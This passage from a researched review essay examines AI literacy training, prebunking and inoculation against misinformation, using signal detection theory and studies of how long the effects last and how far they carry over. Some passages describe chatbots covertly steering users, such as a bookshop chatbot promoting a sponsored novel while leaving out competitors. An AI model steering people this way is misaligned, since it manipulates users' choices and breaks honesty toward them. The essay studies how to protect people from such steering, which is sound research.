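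A longer workshop at a French school had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), pupils aged 13 to 15 spent two hours learning how language models work and fail, and practised judging replies and improving prompts. Two days later, they solved science problems with a chatbot, using suggested prompts that sometimes left out important information. After using one of these poor prompts, pupils from the workshop asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for pupils who had not attended. The workshop pupils' final answers were also slightly better.

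Practice may explain why the workshop changed behaviour when the Estonian text did not. But the French researchers had to assign whole classes by timetable rather than pupils at random, so the classes may have differed from the start, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. The 116 pupils in the analysis were also younger than the Estonian students and did different tasks. As in Fan and colleagues' experiment, self-reports were a poor guide to behaviour, which is another reason not to rely heavily on studies that ask people how much they know about AI.

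None of the four studies followed people long enough to observe drift. Clerc and colleagues also left out detecting sycophancy and checking facts against outside sources, two skills that would matter for drift.

### Literacy as public policy

The EU has made AI literacy a legal duty for organisations. Article 4 of the AI Act originally required organisations that provide AI systems or use them professionally to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* reports that an amendment proposed in November 2025 would have replaced this duty with encouragement.

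The final law kept the duty but weakened it. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), organisations must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else who operates AI systems on their behalf, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. According to the preamble, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. The new wording took effect on 27 July 2026.

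Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, guidance from a German regulator, says that the law requires neither certificates nor a standard course, so organisations can choose their own training. It suggests starting with the basics of AI and its general risks, then covering the systems the organisation uses, and finally the needs of particular jobs.

This does little for the people a chatbot might steer. The duty covers a bookshop's staff but not its customers, even though the Act's definition of AI literacy extends to people AI systems affect. Schools could reach far more people, and the regulation's preamble suggests that governments draw on the *AI Literacy Framework for Primary and Secondary Education*, a joint project of the European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

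### Habits that wait for suspicion

A *suspicion-triggered* habit starts only when something seems wrong, such as when someone thinks a photograph looks fake and runs a reverse image search to see where else it has appeared. A *routine* habit runs whether or not anything seems wrong. Komissarov's student, for example, asked for faults before praise on every project. Lateral reading can be either, depending on whether a reader looks up only the websites that seem odd or every unfamiliar one.

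In the bookshop experiment, only about one in five people who used the persuading chatbot became suspicious, so few would have checked the sponsored book if they checked only when suspicious. Buyers who always read a few outside reviews before choosing would have checked it even if they suspected nothing.

Routine checking habits take more effort. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) points out that reverse image searches are demanding and slow even when people run them only on suspect pictures. *Moving Beyond Willpower* (2026) argues that fact-checking strategies such as lateral reading depend on people having the willpower to use them in the moment. It recommends teaching students to redesign their information environment instead, so that better information reaches them. A chatbot user might do this by leaving a standing instruction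 to list the main objections to any plan.

Komissarov's traffic-light system is a compromise because users decide when to check an answer by the level of risk. People can usually tell that a contract is important, even if they can't tell that a chatbot is steering them. But users wouldn't mark a question about running shoes as red, and drift may consist largely of small recommendations on questions like that.

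## Better judgement or more suspicion

Someone who calls every headline false will catch all the false ones but also reject all the true ones. So when trained people catch more false headlines than untrained people, the training may have taught them to recognise false headlines, or it may only have made them more suspicious of everything.

Some prebunking research can't distinguish better judgement from more suspicion, because it measures only how people respond to misleading material. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* pooled 40 studies with 85,373 participants. Its two main outcomes were how credible people found misleading content and how likely they said they were to share it. A campaign that taught people to distrust all news would improve both outcomes.

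### Measuring the two separately

*Signal detection theory* is a statistical method for separating skill from suspicion. It grew out of work on radar, as the John Templeton Foundation's *Gullibility's Mirror Image* recounts. A radar operator who reports every blip as a plane will never miss one, but will raise many false alarms. Batailler and colleagues were the first to apply the theory to fake news, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News* (2022).

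When a reader tries to detect false news items, a *hit* is a false item that the reader calls false, and a *false alarm* is a true item that the reader calls false. H is the share of false items that are hits, and F is the share of true items that are false alarms.

The theory assumes that each item strikes the reader as more or less dubious. These impressions form one bell curve for true items and another for false items, which seem more dubious on average. The reader sets a cut-off somewhere along this scale and calls everything beyond it false. *Discrimination*, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. *Response bias*, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. Both come from the same two percentages:

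$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

The function z converts a percentage into the point on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre, that has that percentage of the area under the curve below it. Half of the area lies below the centre, so z(50%) is 0. z(70%) is about 0.52, and z(30%) is about −0.52 because its point is below the centre.

A d′ of 0 means that the reader can't tell true from false at all. A negative c means that the reader leans towards answering "false", and a positive c means a lean towards "true". (Some researchers count "true" as the signal instead, which leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c.)

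Suppose that a group of readers starts with 70% hits and 30% false alarms, and that two training courses change their answers in different ways:

| | Hits | False alarms | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 30% | 0.52 | −0.52 | 1.05 | 0 |
| After course A | 80% | 42% | 0.84 | −0.20 | 1.04 | −0.32 |
| After course B | 75% | 25% | 0.67 | −0.67 | 1.35 | 0 |

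Course A's readers catch more falsehoods than course B's, but only because they have become more suspicious. They are no better than before at telling true from false, whereas course B's readers are. Counting only the falsehoods readers catch therefore makes course A look better.

The difference matters more when falsehoods are rare. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 headlines, 50 are false. Before training, readers catch 35 of the false headlines and reject 285 true ones. After course A, they catch 40 false headlines and reject 399 true ones, which is five more and 114 more than before. After course B, they catch about 38 false headlines and reject about 238 true ones.

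People also already tend to err on the side of doubt. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, pooled 303 results from 67 papers, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. In 298 of the results, people rated true news as more accurate than false news, but in 203, they made more errors on true news than on false news. Making such readers more suspicious may not improve their judgement.

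Many researchers use a simpler measure called *discernment*, which subtracts people's average accuracy rating for false news from their average for true news. This takes true news into account, but it can rise when people become more suspicious without getting better at telling true from false. Suppose that a trusting reader, with 40% hits and 10% false alarms, becomes more suspicious and moves to 70% and 30%. The gap between hits and false alarms has grown from 30 points to 40, but d′ has barely changed, from about 1.03 to about 1.05. The gap grew almost entirely because the reader is more willing to say "false".

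### What the games taught

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) applied this criticism to the best-known inoculation games. It reanalysed data from five published papers, four on *Bad News* and one on *Go Viral!*, a five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation. In most of these experiments, people rated true and false items before and after playing, and the original researchers compared the average ratings. Two of the five papers left the true items out of their main analysis or did not report them.

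People had rated the items on seven-point scales, so Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had more to work with than a single pair of percentages. They treated each point on the scale as a possible cut-off, calculated the rates of hits and false alarms at each one, and plotted them as a curve. The area under the curve measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a more trusting rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

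In the largest dataset, average discrimination among 13,564 people who played *Bad News* rose from 0.88 to 0.91. The choice of headlines may explain this small gain. One of the two true headlines was that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border, which hardly anyone would doubt after playing for 15 minutes. The false headlines were inventions, such as a pay dispute delaying the next series of *Game of Thrones*. Players could become more suspicious of the false headlines while still believing the one about the wall, which would raise their scores without any improvement in judgement.

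A smaller experiment used less familiar true headlines, such as one about poor television ratings for the Super Bowl. The 96 people who played *Bad News* became more suspicious of true and false items alike. Their discrimination between the two went from 0.73 to 0.75, a change that could easily be due to chance. The 102 people who played *Tetris* instead changed little in either respect.

A week after playing *Go Viral!*, people were better at telling true headlines from false ones than they had been at the start, but so were people who had played *Tetris*. The later test used different headlines, which were probably easier to judge.

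Across all the experiments, discrimination improved by a d of 0.17 among people who played the inoculation games and 0.09 among those in control groups, a difference that was not statistically significant. Suspicion rose by 0.57 among players and 0.16 among controls, and that difference was significant. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games mostly make people more willing to call things false. They added that players might demand more evidence before believing anything, or that everything might look more dubious to them.

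This is good evidence that the games raised suspicion in these experiments, but weaker evidence that they taught nothing. The reported statistics imply that the games' advantage in discrimination could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4, and researchers in this field would be pleased to find a gain near the top of that range. The *Bad News* experiments also used very few true items. With three true items, a person's false alarm rate can only be 0, a third, two-thirds or 1, so the measure is crude.

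Maertens and colleagues (2020) make a similar point in the supplement to one of the reanalysed papers. Among 58 people who played *Bad News*, the average reliability rating of real news fell from 5.71 to 5.30 out of 7. They call this measure unreliable because it rests on so few items, and mention a related study in which ratings of real news rose. The objection is fair, though the original researchers chose to include so few items.

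A broader review from the same year was more favourable to inoculation. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, pooled 42 studies with 42,530 participants and included texts and infographics as well as games. Inoculation made misinformation less credible to participants (d = 0.36) and real information more credible (d = 0.20). Discernment also improved (d = 0.20), though only 12 of the studies measured it.

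On average, inoculation increased people's trust in real information, whereas suspicion alone should have reduced it. However, part of that increase may come from studies that told people the facts, as content-based inoculation often does. Lu and colleagues found that real information gained most credibility in studies of climate change. A reader who has just learned a fact will naturally find it more credible. This is useful, but it isn't the general skill that a game like *Bad News* is supposed to teach. The individual results also varied widely, and in the two studies that measured discernment for health information alone, the gain was small (0.06) and not significant.

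### Warnings and tips

A 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues is indirect evidence that inoculation raises suspicion without improving discrimination, though Stafford treats it as independent confirmation in *Helping people spot misinformation*, a newsletter article about the dispute. Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation, but no inoculation games, and they compared average ratings instead of using signal detection theory. Their results bear more on literacy training and public warnings than on inoculation games.

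In one study, 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong saw a mock Facebook page with two posts, then rated three true claims and two false ones. In the United States, five of the six kinds of post reduced belief in the false claims, and four of the six increased doubt about the true ones. In Poland, only the fact-checks reduced belief in the false claims, while four of the six again increased doubt about the true ones. Nothing had a significant effect in Hong Kong, where the participants were younger.

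The literacy tips came in two versions, the usual one on spotting misinformation and another on spotting political bias. In the United States, the misinformation tips slightly reduced belief in false claims and did not significantly increase doubt about true ones. The political bias tips, which the researchers had hoped would do less damage, increased doubt about true claims in both countries and did not significantly reduce belief in false ones. Neither version improved discernment. The lesson consisted of only two posts, so the study provides little evidence about a full course, but many public campaigns offer people about that much teaching.

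Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite another experiment in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. They argue that rejecting true information can do more harm than believing false information. Someone who rejects sound evidence about vaccines may go unvaccinated, whereas the false belief that 5G masts cause COVID-19 has mostly led people to damage masts.

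### The reply

Proponents of inoculation responded with a much larger reanalysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025). It covered 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and used a hierarchical model, which estimates all the experiments together while allowing each to have its own result. Games and videos both improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious or more trusting overall.

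This contradicts Modirrousta-Galian and Higham on both counts. Simchon and colleagues analysed far more experiments and included videos, so they could detect gains that the earlier reanalysis might have missed. According to Stafford, inoculated people did better than the control groups at every level of suspicion. Stafford also praises the open data and the plan registered in advance.

Stafford's one hesitation is that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, pooling them will make the estimate more precise but not more accurate. For example, the false items might carry clear signs of falsehood that real misinformation usually lacks. People could then raise their d′ by learning to spot those signs, without getting better at judging what they see online. Stafford knows of no such flaw and became more inclined to think that inoculation works.

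Details of the earlier experiments give this worry some support. In the *Bad News* experiment with the Super Bowl headline, the researchers wrote all 18 false items themselves, three for each of the six techniques that the game teaches. A test like this shows whether players learned the lesson, but it is a poorer guide to whether the lesson is useful, because misinformation elsewhere need not use the same six techniques.

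*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* drew on a wider range of interventions, and its results are closer to those of the critics. It is a network meta-analysis, which compares several treatments at once, including pairs that no experiment has tested side by side, by way of the control groups they have in common. It covered 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and used each person's own answers instead of published averages. In its main analysis, the estimates for three of the interventions were as follows, with the sign of c reversed to match the convention used above:

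| Compared with no intervention | Change in d′ (95% range) | Change in c (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | 0.00 (−0.13 to 0.14) | −0.10 (−0.21 to −0.01) |
| Media literacy | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.16) | −0.11 (−0.16 to −0.05) |
| Financial incentives | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.31) | 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.09) |

These changes are small. For a reader who starts with 70% hits and 30% false alarms, the inoculation estimate would raise these to about 74% and 34%, which reflects only more suspicion. Media literacy would take the same reader to about 75% and 32%. The evidence that media literacy improves discrimination just misses the usual standard, but this does not show that literacy teaching has no benefit.

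Only financial incentives clearly improved people's ability to tell true from false, and they did so without raising suspicion. This suggests that part of the problem is effort, and that some people can already judge better than they usually do. But paying the public to read the news carefully is not a practical defence.

The inoculation estimate deserves less weight than the size of the whole analysis implies. The supplement to *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions* shows that only 729 of the 19,260 people in the main analysis had received inoculation, compared with 5,015 for media literacy. The researchers also had to convert rating scales into "true" or "false" answers. On scales with an odd number of points, they treated midpoint ratings as missing and excluded people with missing answers. They lost about 28% of participants overall. The *Bad News* experiments used seven-point scales,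 so this rule may have excluded many of the people who could have shown whether inoculation works.

Two other large studies suggest that people's judgement can improve without making them generally distrustful. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* tested whether an inoculation about accuracy made people more likely to call climate statements false regardless of their content. It made people slightly better at recognising false statements that argued for delaying climate action, with an effect of 0.11. Their judgements of true statements for delay, and of true or false statements supporting action, barely changed. The analysis was exploratory and the gain was tiny, but the pattern doesn't look like blanket suspicion.

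*Combating misinformation* tested nine prominent interventions on 33,233 Americans, using true, false and misleading headlines about health and politics. All nine were given the same test, so differences between them could not come from one team picking easier headlines than another, a problem with most comparisons in this field. A wide variety of the interventions improved discernment, both when people judged accuracy and when they decided what to share. Because the interventions work in different ways, training of this general kind could help even if inoculation theory is wrong.

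Inoculation games and videos probably improve judgement a little on the sort of items their designers use for testing. It is much less certain that they do so on items chosen by anyone else. The risk of added suspicion seems to depend on the particular lesson and headlines, so the results for one game or set of tips can't be assumed to apply to another.

### Applying the measure to chatbots

The same arithmetic works for advice from a chatbot, provided that some of the advice is right and some is wrong. In Puppart and Aru's experiment with Estonian students, rejecting one of ChatGPT's wrong suggestions counts as a hit, and rejecting a correct one counts as a false alarm. If students rejected every suggestion that they did not accept, the group averages give these results:

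| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General introduction only | 44.1% | 19.1% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Full text about ChatGPT | 51.3% | 36.8% | 0.37 | 0.15 |

Both groups leaned towards trusting ChatGPT, though the students who had read the full text did so less. But their discrimination, meaning how well they told good advice from bad, was only about half that of the other group. With so few students these figures are very rough, and the text may not have made anyone's judgement worse. The figures still illustrate how a lesson could leave students worse off even if it helped them catch slightly more of the chatbot's errors, because they also rejected more of its good advice.

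Steering is harder to fit into this scheme. A chatbot promoting a sponsored novel may describe it accurately and leave out competing books, so a reader who checked each sentence would find nothing false. Researchers could instead treat the whole conversation as the item and ask people whether someone had told the chatbot to sell them something. The researchers wrote the instructions, so they would know the right answer, and could count accusing a neutral chatbot of bias as a false alarm. Experiments that measure only how far a persuasive chatbot moves people can't show whether those who resisted it would also have ignored an honest one.

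Drift is even harder to measure this way. Suppose a traveller asks chatbots for hotel recommendations for two years and gradually comes to prefer large American chains. Every recommendation may have been accurate, and none changed the traveller's taste on its own, so there is no single item to judge. There is also no correct answer, because a taste for such chains is neither true nor false. Researchers therefore cannot count hits and false alarms or calculate d′. Even if a training course raised everyone's score on headlines, the scores would not show whether it protects people from a slow change in what they want.

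## How long the protection lasts

Most tests of inoculation and literacy training take place within minutes of the lesson, but a chatbot user needs the lesson weeks or months later, when nobody has mentioned manipulation. McGuire thought protection might grow for a few days, as people found their own reasons for a belief, and then fade. More recent experiments suggest that it starts to fade immediately.

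### A text, a game and a video

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) describes the most systematic test, a set of five experiments with 11,759 Americans. In the first, some participants read a text that explained the scientific consensus that humans are warming the planet and inoculated them against attempts to deny it, while a control group sorted words. On the same day, or about 8 or 29 days later, both groups read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree, then estimated what percentage of climate scientists accept human-caused climate change (the correct figure is 97%).

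Among people tested on the same day, the petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80% in the group that had sorted words. In the inoculated group, the average rose from 85% to 92% despite the petition.

Another experiment used the game *Bad News*, and the last three used a short video about emotionally manipulative language. The effect sizes, compared with people who had no inoculation, were as follows (the video figures come from the final experiment):

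| Lesson | Straight away | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | – | 0.23 |

One way to describe the fading is by its half-life, the time an effect takes to halve. If an effect shrinks from d₁ to d₂ over t days at a constant rate, its half-life is:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{t \,\ln 2}{\ln(d_1/d_2)}$$

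For the text, the first 8 days and the following 21 days give very different answers:

$$\frac{8 \times 0.693}{\ln(0.739/0.384)} \approx 8 \text{ days} \qquad\qquad \frac{21 \times 0.693}{\ln(0.384/0.281)} \approx 47 \text{ days}$$

If the effect had kept halving every 8 days, it would have been well under 0.1 by day 29, but it was 0.28. No single rate of decay fits the three averages, which suggest that people lose much of the benefit in the first week or so and the rest more slowly, as tends to happen with forgetting. However, each average came from a different group of people and has a wide margin of error, so a constant half-life of about three weeks still fits within the 95% ranges of all three.

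The experiment also can't rule out McGuire's idea that protection grows at first, because it included no tests between the day of the lesson and about day 8. The text lesson had an advantage over the others, since people could do well on the final question by remembering one fact.

The game's effect had shrunk by about two-thirds after 9 days, but it may not have disappeared. The researchers had planned for 220 people in each group but averaged 135, too few to detect a small effect reliably. The video's effect at 29 days was almost the same size as the game's at 9 days, but it was statistically significant because many more people took part. The game experiment measured only how reliable people found misleading posts, so some of the game's effect could be response bias rather than better judgement.

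The video experiments had a better test. The researchers wrote manipulative and neutral versions of ten news stories and showed each participant one version of each story, so participants could not improve their scores by rating everything as more manipulative.

Maertens and colleagues say in their abstract that the video can remain effective for a month, but in their discussion they say that its effect lost significance within two weeks unless people had a booster. The design of the experiments probably explains the difference. In the final experiment, everyone rated a set of posts straight after the video and again 29 days later, and the researchers count such a test as a booster. In an earlier experiment, the people tested after two weeks had not taken a test before. The effect may therefore last a month when people take a test immediately, but less than two weeks when they don't. Few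 people who see a public information video online will take a test afterwards.

Many participants also dropped out. Almost half were missing by the 29-day test in the text and game experiments, and 60% in the final video experiment. Dropout rates were similar across groups, so the comparisons are still reasonably fair, but people who complete three surveys in a month are probably not typical. Those who finished the final video experiment were 53 on average, compared with 46 in the two earlier ones.

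### Remembering the lesson

McGuire's theory explains resistance mainly by the motivation that threat creates. In the *memory-motivation model* proposed by Maertens and colleagues, motivation also helps people learn and remember the lesson, and how well they remember it largely determines how long their resistance lasts.

To test this, the researchers gave people a 12-question quiz on the lesson and asked how motivated they felt to resist misinformation. Recall generally predicted resistance better than motivation did. In the game experiment, motivation had no significant direct effect on how people rated misleading posts, though it was linked to better recall.

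Such correlations could mislead, because people who remember a lesson well may be more attentive in general. Research on corrections offers some support for the role of memory. In *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022) linked forgetting a correction to believing the misinformation again. Boosters offer a stronger test, since researchers can assign them at random.

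In the final video experiment, inoculated people watched a second video about 9 days after the first. One version repeated the original. A "threat" version used emotional music and warned of manipulation without explaining how it works, and a "memory" version explained the technique again without the music or the warning. The effects at 29 days, again compared with people who had no inoculation, were:

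| Second video | Effect at 29 days |
|---|---|
| Unrelated to manipulation | 0.23 |
| Threat only | 0.26 |
| Original repeated | 0.25 |
| Memory | 0.44 |

The memory video more than restored the original effect of 0.30, and judging from the reported figures, its advantage over the unrelated video was unlikely to be due to chance. The threat video added almost nothing, but it also didn't make people more motivated, so the experiment can't show what extra motivation would have done. John Banas, whose meta-analysis with Rains appears earlier, reviewed the paper for the journal. In the published *Peer Review File*, he doubted that the threat video could have worked, because people also need some content to think about.

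The results for the repeated video are harder to reconcile with the model. It improved recall slightly more than the memory video did (d = 0.33 compared with 0.27), yet people who watched it were hardly any better at spotting manipulation than those who watched the unrelated video. People may remember what a lesson contained without being able to use it, or the repeated video may have bored them.

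The other boosters had less clear benefits. At day 29, the effect was 0.48 for people who had reread the climate text after about 8 days and 0.28 for those who had read it once, but the difference was not significant. A five-minute sequel to *Bad News* improved players' recall but had no detectable effect on their ratings of misleading posts. Maertens and colleagues write that boosters consistently helped to restore the effects, which overstates their results. Reminding people how a technique works is promising, but only one experiment has clearly shown that it helps.

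### Five months on Instagram

Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) report much longer-lasting protection in a field study, *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*. They showed a 19-second advertisement to 375,597 Instagram users aged 18 to 34 in the United Kingdom. The advertisement warned about emotional manipulation and gave an example of fearmongering, a made-up headline linking yoga to "terrifying full body cancer".

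Between one and ten days later, the researchers posted a one-question quiz that showed another made-up headline and asked whether it used fearmongering or a false dilemma. Among people who had watched the advertisement, 60% correctly chose fearmongering, compared with 38% in a control group. Five months later, the figures were 66% and 44%.

The quiz had only 806 responses the first time, 403 from each group. The researchers used birth months to decide who would see the advertisement, which is a sensible substitute for random assignment, but they then limited the trained group to people who chose to watch at least half of it, about 12% of those it reached. They did not filter the control group in the same way, for example by keeping only people who had watched half of another educational advertisement.

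People who watch an advertisement about manipulation are probably more interested in the subject than people who scroll past. The response rates fit this: the trained group answered the quiz 0.85% of the times it was shown, compared with 0.34% for the control group. The trained group was also about three times as likely to click a link to learn more. Van der Linden and colleagues attribute the extra clicks to the advertisement, but interested people would click more even without it.

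This could also explain why the advantage did not fade. A lesson that people forget should have less effect after five months, whereas a lasting difference between two kinds of people would stay about the same. The researchers suggest that a lesson about a single technique is easier to remember, which may be true. They also say they don't know whether the same people answered both times. In the second round, 244 people from the trained group and 432 from the control group responded.

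With only one question, the study can't show that anyone's judgement improved. The correct answer was the technique in the advertisement, so viewers could succeed by recognising it. There was no honest headline that they could wrongly call manipulative, so d′ can't be calculated. Oddly, the control group did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that many people found the "false dilemma" option attractive.

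If the advertisement caused the whole 21-point gap and people who skipped it learned nothing, the average gain among everyone it reached would be about 2.6 points (12% of 21). That might still be worthwhile at $8.25 per thousand showings, but it is much smaller than the headline result.

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, paid for the study and the campaign and helped plan both. Three of the five researchers worked for Reality Team, which helped run the campaign, and the other two had received research funding from Jigsaw. At least one Jigsaw employee also co-wrote Maertens and colleagues' paper. Google sells advertising, so it has an interest in a remedy that takes the form of an advertisement. The researchers disclosed all this and published their data, and the weaknesses in the design would matter whoever had paid. Still, someone without a stake in the result should repeat the study with a better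 control group.

### An election and its rumours

*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) provides more reliable evidence, but over a shorter period. Just before the 2024 American presidential election, the researchers randomly assigned 5,432 registered voters to receive either a prebunking or neutral material on another voting topic. GPT-4o delivered both, usually through a chatbot and sometimes through an article. The prebunking addressed claims either that non-citizens were voting in large numbers or that electoral rolls were full of dead people. Everyone then read real articles that made the false claims about their topic.

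Immediately afterwards, people who had received the prebunking believed the rumours less than the others, by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10. When the researchers contacted them again after the election, at least a week later, the difference was 0.20 points and still statistically significant. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether the difference had shrunk.

The effect is small, but 81% of the participants returned for the follow-up, and the analysis included people who had barely looked at the material. Unlike the Instagram result, this one therefore doesn't depend on selecting the people who paid attention. The participants had also lived through the end of a real campaign, when they may well have met similar rumours elsewhere.

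The prebunking also briefly increased confidence in the national election, by 0.16 points. After the election, the difference was 0.08 points and no longer distinguishable from zero. Republicans' confidence rose sharply after their candidate won, and this shift may have hidden any remaining effect. Linegar and colleagues show that a specific belief can stay changed while a broader attitude changes with events.

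### How long literacy lessons last

Tips for spotting false news have had a lasting effect in some places but not in others. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment* (Guess et al., 2020) tested tips modelled on a large campaign that reached people in 14 countries. The tips improved discernment between mainstream and false headlines by 26.5% in a representative American sample and by 17.5% in a highly educated online sample in India. Several weeks later, the improvement was still measurable in the United States but not in India. The tips had no effect in a largely rural part of northern India, where far fewer people use social media.

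The tips also lowered trust in mainstream headlines, though by less than they lowered trust in false ones. A change in discernment can partly reflect general suspicion, so the American result shows that an effect lasted for several weeks but does not establish that people's judgement improved.

Dobber, Strikovic and Tulin (2026), in *Rhyme or reason*, suspected that people forget literacy lessons because the lessons contain too much advice. They replaced the usual list of tips with a short message built around a Dutch rhyme, which translates as "Does it feel odd? That means it is not true!" About 500 people in the Netherlands took part. Straight after the lesson, those who had read the rhyme judged an average of 4.77 of 7 news posts correctly, compared with 4.43 for people given conventional tips and 4.40 for a control group. The advantage over the control group was small and only just statistically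 significant.

Two days later, the rhyme group scored 4.07 and the conventional group 4.02. The researchers had not invited the control group back, and the second set of posts may have been harder, so the fall in scores does not show that people had forgotten everything. But both trained groups saw the same posts, and the rhyme group had lost almost all of its advantage over the conventional group. People may forget to use even easy advice. The rhyme is also risky, because many true things feel odd.

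Other follow-ups are also mixed. In Belgium, *Building resilience* found that short news literacy messages still worked after two weeks, whereas the German lessons in lateral reading and claim searching had no detectable effect after the same interval. In a Hungarian experiment, *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family*, people who had received training were slightly better than a control group at telling real political news from false news four weeks later (d = 0.21). They rated real news no lower than the control group did, so they had not become suspicious of news in general. However, a Bayesian analysis found that the data were about four times as likely if the training had no effect on the ability to tell real news from false news as if it had one.

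Teaching in school does not guarantee a longer effect. Uppsala University's *Source criticism in school requires more than isolated interventions* describes a study of 459 Swedish upper secondary pupils in their ordinary classrooms. They played *Bad News*, attended a digital workshop on fact-checking or had lessons on misinformation within their normal subjects. None of these short interventions had a long-term effect on how well pupils told credible news from misleading news.

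### One lesson and daily use

These follow-ups used headlines, petitions and rumours, so they give only a rough idea of how long a lesson would protect someone who uses a chatbot for months. If the lesson's effect faded as the climate text's did, and the slower half-life of 47 days continued after the last test, the effect would fall below 0.1 after about 14 weeks and to almost nothing within a year. Someone who took the lesson in January and talked to a chatbot every day would have little protection in most of that year's conversations.

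Further exposure may also weaken a defence faster than forgetting alone. Craig and Vijaykumar found in *One Dose Is Not Enough* that corrective information about COVID-19 helped less if people saw misinformation afterwards. A chatbot's influence can also last, as with the changes in moral judgement still present 14 days after a short conversation. A daily user who had the lesson only once may have many more conversations before one such change wears off.

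Daily use might sometimes strengthen a lesson, since practice helps people remember. A shopper who suspects a chatbot of making a sales pitch and then finds a "Sponsored" label has had a small booster. But this only works if people notice the pitch and find out whether they were right, and someone whose tastes are drifting may never get that feedback.

The evidence could justify a short test right after the lesson and one reminder about ten days later. The reminder should explain again how the technique works, because warning people of the danger added little. In the final video experiment, the benefit remained about 20 days after the memory video, so monthly reminders would be reasonable to test next. Nobody in the five experiments received more than one booster.

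In the *Peer Review File*, Maertens and colleagues speculate that more than five boosters would make the effects last for many months. They were answering a reviewer who objected to calling 30 days "long-term" and to comparing the lessons with vaccines, some of which protect for decades. Research on memory makes this speculation plausible, but basing a yearly programme on it would be guesswork.

Inoculation is easier to time when the date of an attack is known. Election officials can prebunk rumours a week or two before the vote, and Linegar and colleagues' results suggest that much of the effect would last until then. Drift has no such date, so there is no obvious time to schedule the lesson or to stop giving reminders. A warning at the start of each conversation, like the paragraph Orchinik and Rand tested, would give users little time to forget it. However, someone would have to keep showing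 it, and users might stop reading a notice they saw every day.

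## How far the protection carries over

People can remember a lesson well and still fail to apply it elsewhere. Someone who watches a video about emotional language and then spots it in invented posts has learned what the video was meant to teach. To protect that person in daily life, the lesson must also carry over to other tricks, real platforms and judgements about what is true, and it must affect what they do.

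The measured effect of five inoculation videos depended heavily on the question people answered afterwards. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made 90-second videos about emotional language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies (presenting two options as the only ones), scapegoating and personal attacks. They tested each video on about 1,000 Americans, who watched either that video or an unrelated one and then rated ten invented posts, each shown at random in a manipulative or a neutral version.

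Averaged over the five experiments, the videos improved people's ability to recognise the technique by d = 0.50. The effect was 0.21 on how well they separated trustworthy from untrustworthy posts and 0.17 on which posts they said they would share. Both effects were less than half as large as the effect on recognising the technique, even though the same people rated the same posts minutes after the lesson.

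### From taught to untaught techniques

*Cross-protection* is resistance to arguments or techniques that the training did not cover. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) tested for it among 19,735 people aged 45 or over, three months after the 2024 EU elections. Participants watched either highlights of Lionel Messi's football career or a video about one of three tactics: scapegoating, taking information out of context, or discrediting opponents with personal attacks. They then rated how manipulative various statements and headlines were, and said which tactic, if any, each one used.

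The 50-second videos improved ratings for the tactic they covered, with effects between 0.08 and 0.12. Viewers rated manipulative items as more manipulative than the control group did, and neutral items about the same, which suggests that their judgement improved slightly without added suspicion. The researchers also tested the long videos against tactics they didn't cover, and report better ratings in three of the six pairings. The video about missing context helped with both scapegoating and personal attacks. Practice may explain some of this improvement on other tactics, because viewers always rated eight items on the tactic their video covered first. By the time they reached the other tactics, they had rated more items on average than the control group.

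When people had to name the tactic, the reported effects were larger, between 0.20 and 0.38 for the long videos, but the scoring inflates them. The researchers took the share of manipulative items that a person labelled correctly and subtracted the share of neutral items that the person labelled correctly, so mistakes on neutral items raise the score. If H is the share of manipulative items labelled correctly and F is the share of neutral items wrongly given a tactic, then:

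$$\text{score} = H - (1 - F) = H + F - 1$$

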